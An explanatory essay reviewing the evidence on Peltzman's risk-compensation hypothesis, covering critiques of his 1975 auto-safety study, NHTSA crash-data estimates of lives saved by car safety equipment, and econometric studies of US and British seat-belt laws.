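Peltzman also left open whether the standards were worth having. David Henderson, who posted the OSHA chart, writes on Econlib that he attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results and argued that faster driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. As Henderson recalls, Peltzman was asking only whether the law had achieved its stated goal of fewer deaths.

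### Unstable equations

The first detailed criticism appeared in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), an exchange in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention*. H. C. Joksch rebuilt the yearly equations and found them too unstable to use for predictions such as the projection to 1972. Joksch also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that important ones were missing.

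Correlated variables make a forecast unreliable in a way that a good fit to past data can hide. Suppose the death rate falls by 3 per cent a year while income grows by 3 per cent a year. One equation attributes the whole fall to the passing of time and gives income no effect. Another says that time alone would cut the rate by 6 per cent a year and that each 1 per cent of extra income adds 1 per cent to it. Both match the past almost perfectly. Now let income growth drop to 1 per cent a year for seven years. The first equation predicts a total fall of 19 per cent and the second a fall of 30 per cent. The second prediction is 14 per cent below the first, which is nearly as large as the saving the two sides were arguing about. (If deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the standards, the standards cut them by 17 per cent.)

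Income, alcohol consumption and speed all rose fairly steadily between 1947 and 1965, which made their effects hard to separate from one another and from a general trend over time. Peltzman estimated seven coefficients from 19 yearly figures, so a small change to the data or the list of variables could raise the estimated effect of one cause and lower that of another.

The role of young drivers was a particular problem because the baby boomers were reaching driving age during the years Peltzman was projecting. Joksch compared the effect the equations attributed to young drivers with those drivers' actual involvement in accidents, and the two disagreed. An equation that underestimates the effect of young drivers predicts too low a death rate for the late 1960s, which makes the standards look ineffective. Overestimating it makes the standards look more effective than they were. Joksch also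 found that the yearly and state results disagreed on other important factors. He built a mock trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models can mislead.

These objections weakened the finding of no effect but did not show that the standards had worked. If an equation is too unstable to predict the death rate for 1972, it cannot show that the standards saved lives either.

### Motorcycles among the pedestrians

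Robertson, who worked on injury prevention, went further and concluded in 1977 that the standards had saved lives. The most damaging criticism of Peltzman was that he had counted motorcyclists as well as pedestrians among deaths outside cars. The number of registered motorcycles in the United States rose several-fold between 1960 and the early 1970s.

In a hypothetical country, 9,000 pedestrians and 1,000 motorcyclists die each year. Seven years later, pedestrian deaths are unchanged, but there are two and a half times as many motorcycles and 2,500 riders die a year. Deaths outside cars have risen by 15 per cent, although car drivers are no more reckless than before. An equation fitted to the years before the motorcycle boom would not predict the rise, so the extra deaths would look like the result of drivers taking more risks in safer cars.

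Robertson changed the model to account for whether cars or motorcycles were involved, and removed variables that were poor proxies. The revised results supported the view that regulation had cut deaths. Car occupants had benefited substantially, helmet laws had reduced deaths among motorcyclists, and the standards had made no difference to pedestrians.

This at least partly explains why Peltzman's two sets of data disagreed. If the extra deaths outside cars came largely from motorcycles becoming more popular nationwide, we wouldn't expect them to be concentrated in the states with the largest numbers of regulated cars. But Robertson also chose which variables to remove, and worked with the same short run of years.

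Peltzman answered Joksch in 1976 and Robertson in 1977, and kept to the original conclusion both times.

### Logarithms or plain numbers

Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found Peltzman's result "quite sensitive to reasonable changes" in the model. Their own analysis of death rates indicated that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

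One such choice is the functional form, the mathematical shape of the equation. Peltzman used logarithms, so in his equation causes change the death rate by percentages. In an equation without logarithms, they change it by fixed amounts. For example, a steady trend changes the rate by the same percentage each year in Peltzman's form, but by the same amount each year in the other.

The estimated effect of a safety law depends on how the death rate would have changed without it. Suppose a country's death rate fell from 10 to 8 in the ten years before a law took effect, and from 8 to 6.2 in the ten years after. The law appears to have helped if the rate would otherwise have fallen by another 20%, to 6.4, but not if it would have fallen by another 2 points, to 6.

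| | Straight-line trend | Logarithmic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Rate falls by 0.2 every year | Rate falls by about 2.2 per cent every year |
| Rate halfway through the first ten years | 9.00 | 8.94 |
| Rate when the law takes effect | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Rate expected ten years later | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Actual rate | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Verdict | Deaths 3 per cent above expectation | Deaths 3 per cent below expectation |

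If 50,000 people died in the final year, the straight-line trend implies that the law caused about 1,600 deaths, while the logarithmic trend implies that it prevented about 1,600. Data from the ten years before the law cannot show which trend is right, because the two curves never differ by more than 0.06 in that period and the ordinary yearly variation in road deaths is many times larger.

A long enough record makes it easier to choose between a linear and a logarithmic trend. A straight line through the American death rates per mile for 1921 and 1966 reaches 1.4 in 1976 and zero in 1979, which is absurd. The actual 1976 rate was more than twice the linear prediction but 18 per cent below the logarithmic one. Semmens and Kresich (1987), two sceptics of regulation, plot the death rate both ways in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, and on the logarithmic scale it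 wobbles around a straight line.

So logarithms suit the long decline better, but they may not suit every cause in a longer equation, where income might have a proportional effect and alcohol a fixed one. Nor do they always show that the law helped, since Peltzman's equation used logarithms and showed no benefit. A trustworthy answer requires running the equation in several reasonable forms and reporting whether the result holds. If the result changes sign between forms, it depends more on the choice of form than on the cars.

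Studies must also choose whether to measure deaths per mile or per person. Semmens and Kresich note that road deaths per person were about the same in 1985 as in 1925, at 19 per 100,000, because Americans were driving so much more. If safer cars encourage people to travel more, a rate per mile will miss the deaths that the extra travel causes. A rate per person includes those deaths, but it also includes deaths from extra driving that came from higher incomes and new suburbs rather than from the standards.

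### Better data, smaller offsets

By the mid-1980s researchers had more years of data, and their estimates moved away from Peltzman's. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used national yearly data, as Peltzman had, and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering effect of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. They argued that policymakers should ask how much offsetting occurs, rather than whether it exists.

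Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, stayed closest to the original study, re-estimating Peltzman's basic model on richer data. The paper found that the standards had been important in reducing deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting. Because the model was largely the same, the different result must come mostly from the data. This counts against the view that the 1975 result was robust and that later authors overturned it by switching methods.

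*Automobile safety regulation* (Robertson, 1984) gave the largest estimates, of about 45,000 lives saved from 1975 to 1978 and 105,000 from 1975 to 1982. Its model allowed the effect to grow as new standards came into force and more cars complied, rather than assuming the full effect began when Congress acted in 1966. That is more realistic, since old cars stayed on the road for years.

About 188,000 people died on American roads in the first four of those years, so on Robertson's figures deaths would have been 24 per cent higher without the standards. That is more than the 20 per cent that Peltzman thought too high. Some of the difference is justified, because more of the cars on the road met the standards in 1978 than in 1972. But an estimate above the engineers' figure leaves no room for either of Peltzman's offsets, and it probably includes some of the effect of other changes that made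 driving safer after 1973, such as the lower speed limit.

In 1980 the economists Björn Lindgren and Charles Stuart also found, unlike Peltzman, that traffic safety regulation had reduced deaths in Sweden. Sweden is a useful check on the American results because its laws, population and economy changed at different times. One complication is that Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, and accidents fell for a time as drivers took unusual care.

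Half a century after Peltzman, researchers studying Swedish road safety still have to test whether to use plain death rates or their logarithms. Sweden's parliament adopted a road-safety policy called Vision Zero in 1997, and economists have since tried to estimate its effect with synthetic controls, a method that builds a comparison country out of a weighted mix of real ones. The ordinary version of the method fits Sweden badly because the country's death rate was already so low before 1997. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) therefore applies an improved version to both plain death rates and their logarithms and compares the two, using data from Sweden and nine other countries from 1970 to 2015.

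### Where the dispute ended

The dispute was not fully settled, but later work did not support Peltzman's estimate. Using different variables, a different form of equation or better data moved the result towards lives saved. There was more support for the claim that offsetting behaviour exists. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) count most tests up to that time as finding some of it, though the majority used national or state totals, with the weaknesses of such data. Some offset is compatible with a large net benefit. If the engineers' 17 per cent cut was right and drivers cancelled a quarter of it, the standards still cut deaths by about 13 per cent.

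Later accounts of Peltzman's results have gone to both extremes. *Give PrEP a chance*, a medical paper about HIV prevention, describes them as "since proven to be erroneous". That is fair for his finding that the standards had zero net effect, but too strong if it also refers to his idea that drivers changed their behavior in response. Meanwhile, many economists still teach the 1975 result without mentioning the later re-estimates.

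In 2016 Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. Peltzman added that the critics accept the basic theory and that the debate continues over how large the response is in particular cases. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way* (2025), Peltzman agreed that the effect means only that the benefits of regulation may be overestimated, and asked people to wear their seat belts.

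In the 2016 interview, Peltzman also remembered the finding differently. He said accidents had become more frequent but less harmful, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same, whereas the 1975 paper found that fewer occupants and more pedestrians died. The 2016 version does not depend on extra pedestrian deaths, so Robertson's criticism does not apply to it, but it also lacks the evidence that made the paper persuasive.

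The other half of the original argument has held up better. In the published lecture *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, Peltzman (2007) names two ways in which markets undermine regulation. People change their behaviour, and progress without regulation often brings the same benefits "more slowly and quietly". For cars, the second is the voluntary uptake of safety equipment, which NHTSA now tries to subtract from its own estimates. Most of the critics' regressions compare deaths with a projection and do not separate out the equipment that would have appeared anyway.

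### Why the yearly figures could not settle it

The choice of equation was a bigger obstacle than random variation. Suppose the death rate scatters by about 3 per cent around a steady trend, and a researcher fits the trend to 19 years of data. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 8 per cent either way for a forecast seven years ahead, so a cut of 17 per cent would stand out. But that margin is valid only if the equation is correct. Changing the variables, starting year or functional form moves the estimate by far more than 8 per cent, and no formula includes that uncertainty in the margin.

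Data from more years after the law helped less than one would expect, because other factors that affect road safety were changing too. Between 1966 and the late 1970s, the baby boomers began to drive, motorcycles multiplied, states adopted and then repealed helmet laws, fuel prices jumped, Congress lowered the speed limit, and a deep recession came and went. Researchers have about ten yearly figures to estimate the effects of all these changes and of the standards. With ten observations and ten unknown effects, an equation can match the record exactly whatever the standards did. Leaving some factors out makes the equation solvable, but the answer then depends on which ones the researcher omits. *Buckle up or slow down?*, a 1993 re-examination of the question, had the same difficulty, and its estimates were also imprecise.

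Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, tried to get round the shortage of observations by using data on more than 2,600 counties in each of 1970 and 1980. Incomes, schooling, alcohol laws and kinds of road vary widely across so many counties, but the federal car standards vary very little, so estimating their effect still amounts to comparing two dates.

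## Crash data on what car safety equipment achieved

Peltzman and his critics had to infer the effect of the car standards from a few yearly totals. Crash records cover far more cases and let researchers estimate how much a particular device reduces the risk of death in crashes of the same kind. NHTSA has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975, and over the next four decades it published 82 evaluations of single standards or devices. Kahane combined them to estimate how many lives car safety equipment has saved, and the total is large. It is harder to say how many of those lives the federal rules saved, because carmakers would have fitted some of the equipment anyway.

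### Measuring one device

To assess equipment built into cars, NHTSA's analysts usually compare cars of the same model from just before and just after the maker added it. One group of cars may be more numerous or travel further, so they also need a control, such as deaths in crashes that the device could not affect. In an invented example, 1,000 drivers of the older cars died in frontal crashes and 500 in other crashes, while for the newer cars the figures were 791 and 450. Deaths in other crashes fell by 10 per cent, so without the device one would expect 900 frontal deaths in the newer cars. The 791 deaths are 12.1 per cent fewer than that. NHTSA estimates the same reduction for energy-absorbing steering columns, which give way when the driver hits the wheel, in frontal crashes between vehicles.

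Seat belts need another method, because people choose whether to fasten them and cautious people do so more often. If cautious people also have gentler crashes, belts will look better than they are. Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, got round this in 1986 by comparing people in the same car, who had the same crash. Evans's "double-pair" comparison uses two sets of fatal crashes:

- In the first set, the driver wore a belt and the front passenger did not. Suppose 261 drivers and 500 passengers died, a ratio of 0.522.
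- In the second set, neither wore a belt. Suppose 900 drivers and 1,000 passengers died, a ratio of 0.90.

The second ratio measures how dangerous the driver's seat is compared with the passenger's when nobody wears a belt. Dividing 0.522 by 0.90 gives 0.58, so the belt cut the driver's risk of dying by 42 per cent. These counts are also invented, but Evans did find a 42 per cent reduction.

NHTSA's evaluations found that antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths, and that windscreens designed to prevent cuts did not reduce deaths either (The Regulatory Review, *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, 2015). Kahane counted a device only if its effect on deaths was statistically significant. This rule leaves out small real benefits, but it also favours estimates that are too high by chance.

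### From devices to lives saved

To combine the devices, Kahane starts with 1,000 drivers of cars with 1960 equipment who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles. Energy-absorbing steering columns would cut these deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts would cut the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, to 510, and air bags would cut those by 25.3 per cent, to 381. Together the three devices would save 619 drivers. Adding up the percentages would give 794, which is too many because an air bag can't save someone the belt has already saved.

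In the actual calculation, Kahane works backwards from the deaths in the census, checking what equipment each vehicle had and removing the devices one at a time, newest first. If 381 belted drivers died in modern cars, Kahane infers that the equipment saved 619 others. Nobody can identify those 619 people, and Kahane calls this step "a leap of faith".

The order of removal changes each device's share of the lives saved, but not the total. In the example, Kahane credits the steering column with saving 121 lives because he removes it last, from cars with no belts or air bags. Removing it first, from cars that still have both, would add only about 52 deaths to the 381. The estimate for belts also depends on the order. Kahane credits them with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure of 12,174 assumes that nobody wore a belt but every other device stayed in place.

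| Equipment | Lives saved in 2012 | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 2,407 | 79,989 |
| Frontal air bags | 2,930 | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 1,127 | 42,135 |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 1,350 | 34,477 |
| Side-impact protection, including side air bags | 1,512 | 32,288 |
| Better brakes | 482 | 18,350 |
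| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | 6,169 |
| All equipment, including minor items | 27,621 | 613,501 |

Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, saved 1,362 people in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it. At the same rate, it would save about 6,500 people a year if every vehicle had it.

Simons and colleagues estimate that safety equipment saved over 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019, including 40,099 in 2019. These totals assume that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the equipment, which Kahane concedes is hypothetical. If yearly deaths in cars and light trucks had climbed towards 61,000 instead of staying near 32,000, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have avoided driving late at night at weekends.

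The national death rate per mile for car and light-truck occupants fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle equipment, including the growing use of belts, cut the risk by 56 per cent, and that everything else, including roads, medicine, drink-driving laws and changes in who drives, cut it by 57 per cent. Together these leave 0.44 × 0.43, or 0.19, of the 1960 risk. Kahane calculated the second estimate by dividing 0.19 by 0.44, so if the estimate for equipment is too high, the estimate for everything else is too low.

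The decline in risk that safety equipment does not explain looks suspiciously small in the later years. On an index that starts at 100 in 1960, it took the level from 51 in 1983 to 43 in 2012, or about 0.6 per cent a year, even though the share of deaths involving drunk drivers fell from more than 40 per cent to 31 per cent and roads and emergency care improved. Kahane points to a growing number of older drivers and to migration from central cities to outer suburbs, where people drive faster. These changes may be the whole explanation, but the same pattern would appear if the equipment's effect had been overestimated or if drivers took more risks as their cars became safer.

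### How much of this the rules caused

Simons and colleagues credit NHTSA's rules with 63 per cent of the monetary benefits from 1968 to 2019, and equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily with the other 37 per cent. They credit the rules with saving 552,174 lives, or 64 per cent of the total. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards*, credited the standards with saving all 860,000.

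The split depends on the assumption that voluntary fitting would have stayed at its level just before NHTSA proposed the rule, which was 30 per cent in the earlier example. The table extends that example to a case where voluntary fitting would have grown by 15 points a year.

| Model year | Cars with the device | Credited to the rule if voluntary fitting stops at 30% | Voluntary fitting if it grows | Credited to the rule if voluntary fitting grows |
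|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45% | 5 |
| 2 | 100% | 70 | 60% | 40 |
| 3 | 100% | 70 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 100% | 70 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 70 | 100% | 0 |

Under the frozen assumption, the rule gets credit for 300 points over the five years after the base year, compared with 80 under the growing one. The gap then widens by 70 points with every later model year, because the growing assumption gives the rule no further credit. The frozen assumption therefore makes a rule that brought a device forward by a few years look like the permanent cause of most of the device's benefits.

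NHTSA proposed requiring stability control in September 2006, so 2007 is the base model year. Simons and colleagues report that 20.2 per cent of cars and 49.4 per cent of light trucks had it in 2007, up from 12.5 and 16.8 per cent in 2004. All new vehicles had to have it from the 2012 model year. If light trucks had continued to gain about 11 percentage points a year, nearly all new ones would have had it by 2012 without the rule. Cars were gaining less than 3 points a year and at that rate would have taken about three decades, although adoption often speeds up once a device becomes common.

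The method still credits the rule with the device in half of light trucks from 2012 onwards. At the 2012 rate, that half would save about 1,900 lives a year once every light truck on the road had the device. On the straight-line trend, the rule would account for almost none of those lives.

The frozen baseline also makes the rules' share of lives saved rise automatically. In the invented example, the rule is credited with none of the lives saved in the base year, 40 per cent a year later and 70 per cent from then on. In the real estimates, the share that Simons and colleagues credit to the rules passed half in 1986 and has been about 69 per cent for the past two decades. They attribute the rise to later rules taking effect earlier in a device's spread, but some of it comes from new cars replacing old ones while the voluntary figure stays fixed.

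Other choices can understate the effect of regulation. Congress told NHTSA in 2005 to write rules against rollover crashes, so some of the rapid growth of stability control on light trucks may have come from makers expecting a rule. Makers can also withdraw equipment, as General Motors did when it dropped its optional air bags in the mid-1970s after selling few of them. In such a case, a frozen baseline overstates what the market would have done without a rule.

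Simons and colleagues count only improvements beyond the equipment that every 1965 car already had, so their figures exclude anything the states or the Society of Automotive Engineers had made universal by then. They also assume that devices work as well in crashes not reported to the police as in reported ones, and say they don't know whether this makes their estimates too high or too low. The assumption affects the estimates of injuries and damage, not deaths.

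The lives-saved totals also omit the contribution of state belt laws, since they divide credit only between carmakers and NHTSA. Belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's total. Lives saved by all equipment rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, mainly because state laws prompted millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years. People saved by belts in 1988 often needed both the federal equipment rule and the state law.

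### Would carmakers have fitted the equipment anyway?

In the best-known study of voluntary fitting, from 1995, Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston found that buyers were on average willing to pay what an air bag cost, and that carmakers were steadily adding air bags to the vehicles whose buyers would pay. Maheshri and Winston therefore say the 1998 federal requirement for driver and front-passenger air bags was premature.

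The early 1990s are a poor test of what the market does by itself, however. A 1984 federal rule had required makers to phase in either air bags or self-fastening belts, and by the 1990 model year it covered every new car. In 1991 Congress ordered air bags. Makers who fitted them after that were choosing between two ways of obeying the rule, knowing that air bags would soon be compulsory. The study is better evidence that buyers valued air bags than that air bags would have spread as quickly without regulation.

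The earlier history of air bags gives less support for relying on the market. NHTSA first proposed requiring automatic protection in 1969, and almost thirty years passed before every new car had front air bags. Mashaw and Harfst, who generally think that NHTSA's recent rules added little, say that deferring to the industry's timetable on air bags "may well have cost lives".

Mashaw and Harfst divide NHTSA's history into periods. Until 1974, its standards sometimes required innovations that carmakers had not planned and did not expect to help sell cars. From about 1986 to 2002, it wrote few rules. Its later rules on stability control, side impacts and ejection from vehicles were, in their account, mostly cases of "codifying industry practice". If they are right, assuming that voluntary fitting would have stayed at its old level without regulation is a fair guess for equipment that carmakers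 resisted in the early 1970s, but a poor one for equipment they were rapidly adding in the 2000s.

By then carmakers had other reasons to improve safety. People injured in crashes could sue them, and buyers could look up crash-test ratings. IIHS, the research institute of American car insurers, began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond federal standards, and says carmakers have responded to both the standards and the ratings. NHTSA had started a ratings programme in the late 1970s. Kahane counts the belt improvements that followed it as voluntary. The law did not require them, but the government still influenced them. The 37 per cent that Simons and colleagues call voluntary is therefore not an estimate of what would have happened without government involvement.

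### Whether protected drivers crash more

All the effectiveness figures so far describe people who have already crashed. Maheshri and Winston argue that this makes them nearly useless for policy. A person's risk of dying on the road is the product of two things:

risk of death = risk of a crash × risk of dying in that crash

Comparisons of crashed cars measure the second factor. If drivers with better protection go faster or set out in worse weather, the first factor rises, but crash data cannot show this because police don't write reports on trips without a crash. Evans's method also depends on an unusual group, pairs who travel together but differ in whether they wear a belt, and they may not resemble other travellers.

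The first half of this objection is correct. Evans's comparison cancels out the driver's behaviour, because both people in the car had the same driver and the same crash. The comparison of model years can also miss changes in behaviour. If owners of the newer cars drove more recklessly in every respect, deaths in the control crashes would rise too, and the analyst would adjust the difference away. The evaluations therefore estimate effectiveness in the net-effect formula but not the offset share. Simons and colleagues and Kahane in effect assume that share is zero when they convert effectiveness into lives saved.

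Even if belted drivers crash more often, the lives-saved figures may not be far off. If a belt cuts the risk of dying in a given crash by 42 per cent, a driver who has 10 per cent more crashes when belted still has a 36 per cent lower risk of dying (0.58 × 1.10 = 0.638). The driver would need to have 72 per cent more crashes of the same severity to lose the whole benefit. People also cannot respond to protection they don't know about. Few drivers could say whether their steering column collapses or how strong their door locks are, and those two items account for about 122,000 of the lives saved in Kahane's total.

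There is also a good reply to the claim that belts look effective because the people who wear them are unusually cautious. Belt use rose from less than 15 per cent in 1983 to over 80 per cent by 2007. If the caution of early wearers had produced much of the measured benefit, the estimates should have shrunk as ordinary drivers joined them, but Kahane reports that follow-up studies found the effectiveness of belts "quite stable". This does not address the possibility that each new wearer drove a little faster.

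Maheshri and Winston support their case with a table in which crash tests and crash records mostly show seat belts cutting deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states show cuts of 4 to 9 per cent. They treat the difference as a sign of bias, but the state studies measure the effect of seat belt laws, which change the habits of only some people. The table also lists Kahane's figures as results of government crash tests, although they come from records of real crashes.

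Another piece of evidence, which they admit is circumstantial, is that belt use rose from about 70 to 92 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2 per cent. That comparison ignores the growth in driving. Deaths per mile fell by 22 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If belts cut a wearer's risk by 42 per cent, the rise in belt use alone would have lowered occupants' risk by about 13 per cent, which is well within the 22 per cent decline.

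Counting every vehicle, including those that never crash, is a better way to settle the matter. Maheshri and Winston describe a study they did this way with Yidi Wu, on driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. Makers added these systems to different versions of otherwise identical models at different times, which created a natural experiment. The systems cut accidents of all types by 11 to 14 per cent and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. The study covers the whole fleet, so these large reductions already account for any extra risks drivers took.

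The paper contrasts this with a simulation in which automatic braking cut pedestrians' risk of death by up to 85 per cent, and it criticises NHTSA for relying on track tests and crash records in deciding to require the technology in all new cars and light trucks by 2029. The simulation was probably too optimistic, but the gap between the two figures does not show by how much, because one is a best case for pedestrians and the other is an average for all accidents.

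### How wrong the estimates could be

The estimated benefits of the standards as a whole far exceed their costs. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) estimates that safety equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 to the average 2019 car, about 9 per cent of its cost, though makers would have fitted some of that equipment anyway. For all cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019, Simons and colleagues estimate $586 billion in costs and attribute $10.9 trillion in benefits to the standards, or nearly 19 dollars for each dollar spent. If the equipment prevented only a fifth of the deaths, injuries and damage they estimate, the benefits would still be almost four times the costs.

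Faster voluntary fitting affects this ratio less than the count of lives saved, because equipment that makers would have fitted anyway drops out of both the costs and the benefits. However, most of the $10.9 trillion is the value that the analysts place on avoiding early death and lost quality of life. If they count only economic losses such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars, the benefits are $2.3 trillion, and a fifth of that would be less than the rules cost. The costs include only the equipment and the extra fuel to carry it. Maheshri and Winston would add the time and bother of fastening belts, and the loss to buyers who had to pay more for a device than it was worth to them.

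## What seat-belt laws changed

The federal car standards of 1968 applied in every state at once, but each state decided whether to make people wear belts. New York's law took effect in December 1984 and Maine's in December 1995, leaving New Hampshire as the only state without a general law. Because states adopted belt laws at different times, the laws offer a natural experiment that the car standards did not.

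A primary seat-belt law lets police stop a driver for not wearing a belt. A secondary law lets them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, such as speeding. Eight states began with primary laws, while 41 states and the District of Columbia began with secondary laws. By 2019, 27 of those 42 jurisdictions had switched to primary laws.

### How the comparison works

Suppose deaths per 100 million miles fall from 2.5 to 2.2 in a state that passes a belt law, and from 2.0 to 1.9 over the same years in a state that does not. Judging by the second state, the first state's rate would probably have fallen by 0.1 without the law. The law's estimated effect is the other 0.2, which is 8 per cent of 2.5.

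Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, made this comparison for all the states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In outline, their equation for the effect of the laws was:

death rate = state effect + year effect + a × (secondary law) + b × (primary law) + c × (switch from secondary to primary) + effects of income, speed limits, drinking laws and so on

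The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as climate. The year effect accounts for whatever changed across the whole country, including air bags and the gradual replacement of old cars. The year effect removes a problem that Peltzman and his critics could not solve, which was how to separate the effect of the standards from everything else that happened after 1966.

People buckle up more where driving is dangerous, so a plain comparison of states can make belts look harmful. *More Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Seat Belt Laws* (Garbacz, 1992) compared states this way and found that belt laws did nothing for people in cars and seemed to increase deaths among people outside them. Cohen and Einav got a similar pattern when they left out the state effects, with higher belt use linked to more deaths both inside and outside cars. When they included the state effects,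 higher belt use was linked to fewer occupant deaths.

The method would still mislead if states had passed laws because their roads were becoming more dangerous. Cohen and Einav tested whether earlier trends in deaths predicted when a state passed its law, and found no sign that they did. Politics seems to have mattered more. Nearly two-thirds of the public opposed belt laws in a 1984 Gallup poll, according to Maheshri and Winston, and opponents objected mainly that the laws restricted personal freedom and that police could use them to harass black drivers.

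### How many more people buckled up

Before the laws, observers at road junctions saw an average of about 31 per cent of people in front seats wearing belts across the states. Cohen and Einav estimate that a secondary law raised this by 11 percentage points and a primary law by 22. Switching from a secondary to a primary law added about 13 points. The size of the fine made no detectable difference. In the four states that repealed their law and then reinstated it, belt use fell sharply after the repeal and rose again when the law returned.

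Seat-belt laws seemed to have raised belt use sharply but reduced deaths only modestly. *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status* (Dee, 1998) followed the same states over time and found that earlier estimates had greatly overstated the laws' effect on belt use, because they left out other influences that were changing in those years. The corrected gains in belt use were closer to what the modest fall in deaths would imply.

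Dee also found that the laws increased belt use least among men, young people and drinkers, who are the most likely to crash.

### Deaths among people in cars

In 1988 Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan found that the front-seat death rate per mile had fallen by 8.7 per cent in the first eight states with seat-belt laws. Cohen and Einav found smaller effects using a longer record. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's result almost exactly, then extended the data to 2019.

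| Study | Primary law | Secondary law |
|---|---|---|
| Wagenaar and colleagues, first eight states, front seats only | −9.9% | −6.8% |
| Cohen and Einav, 1983–1997, all seats | −5.9% | −4.0% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–2019, same method | −9.1% | −3.8% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 1983–2019, newer estimator | −7.2% | −1.4%, not distinguishable from zero |

The newer estimator avoids a flaw in the standard equation, which compares states that are just adopting a law partly with states that already have one. Suppose a law cuts deaths by 5 per cent at first and by 8 per cent a few years later, as police and drivers get used to it. If one state adopts the law while an earlier adopter is seeing the further 3-point fall, the equation treats those 3 points as a national trend and subtracts them from the new adopter's 5. The law then seems to have cut deaths by only 2 per cent. The newer method,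 which the econometricians Sun and Abraham published in 2021, compares adopting states only with states that never adopted the law.

For belt laws, however, that leaves a poor comparison group. The only states that never had a secondary law are New Hampshire and the eight that went straight to primary laws, most of them in the mid-1980s. Comparing secondary-law states with this group tends to make secondary laws look useless, because deaths in the comparison states were falling under stricter laws. Anderson and colleagues also tried ending the data early, so that the comparison was with states that had no belt law at all. They still estimated that secondary laws reduced deaths by only 1 to 2 per cent, with margins of error wide enough to include Cohen and Einav's 4 per cent. Their estimate for primary laws in these shorter runs was 4 to 5 per cent, at or below the bottom of their overall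 range of 5 to 9.

Anderson and colleagues also traced the death rate year by year around the start of primary enforcement. Before adopting it, states had followed the same trend as the others. Their occupant death rate dropped by about 5 per cent in the year the law took effect and was almost 9 per cent lower from the fourth year on. Some of the apparent growth in the effect may come from how the researchers dated the laws, because they counted a law that began in December as covering the whole year.

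The evidence on switching from secondary to primary enforcement is much less settled. Anderson and colleagues' main equation gives a fall of about 1 per cent, which could easily be chance, but weighting states by population raises the estimate to 3.6 per cent. ISHN's *Tougher seat belt laws save lives* reports an IIHS study that estimated a 7 per cent fall in driver deaths. If a switch really adds 13 percentage points to belt use, an effect nearer the higher estimates is plausible.

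### The British law of 1983

Britain made belts compulsory in the front seats of cars and vans on 31 January 1983, at first for a three-year trial. The law took effect across the country on one day, so there was no late-adopting region to use for comparison. But belt use rose much further than in any American state. It went from about 50 to 97 per cent on motorways and from 25–30 to 90 per cent on minor roads in towns, according to Department of Transport figures quoted in Blakemore's 1986 magazine article *Trial Goes Full Circle*. A rise that large on a known date should be clearly visible in monthly casualty figures.

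The department asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics to study the law's effect on casualties. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, used a structural time-series model, which treats each series as a slowly changing level and slope plus a seasonal pattern, and estimates how much the level shifted when the law began. Because the trend can change over time, their result depends less on extending a straight line than the projections from 1966 did. The number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23 per cent. Among rear-seat passengers, whom the law did not cover, it rose by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent.

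New drink-driving rules came into force in May 1983, which makes the belt law's effect harder to isolate. Broughton (1990), in *Trends in Drink/Driving Revealed by Recent Road Accident Data*, separated the two effects by comparing casualties between 10 pm and 4 am, when most drink-driving happens, with those during the rest of the day. Broughton initially estimated that the two measures together cut car-occupant deaths by 25 per cent, or about 595 in the first year. That figure was higher than every separate estimate by road type and time of day, so Broughton settled on about 500, of which the drink-driving rules accounted for roughly 50. On those numbers, the belt law cut car-occupant deaths, including those in rear seats, by about 19 per cent.

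### Deaths among people outside the car

As with the 1960s standards, the most direct test of risk compensation is whether more pedestrians and cyclists died.

Most American results show no change. Wagenaar and colleagues found no change in the first eight states. Cohen and Einav found no significant effect of belt use on non-occupant deaths, or on the number of reported accidents in a smaller set of 17 states. In Anderson and colleagues' main results, all the effects on non-occupants are close to zero.

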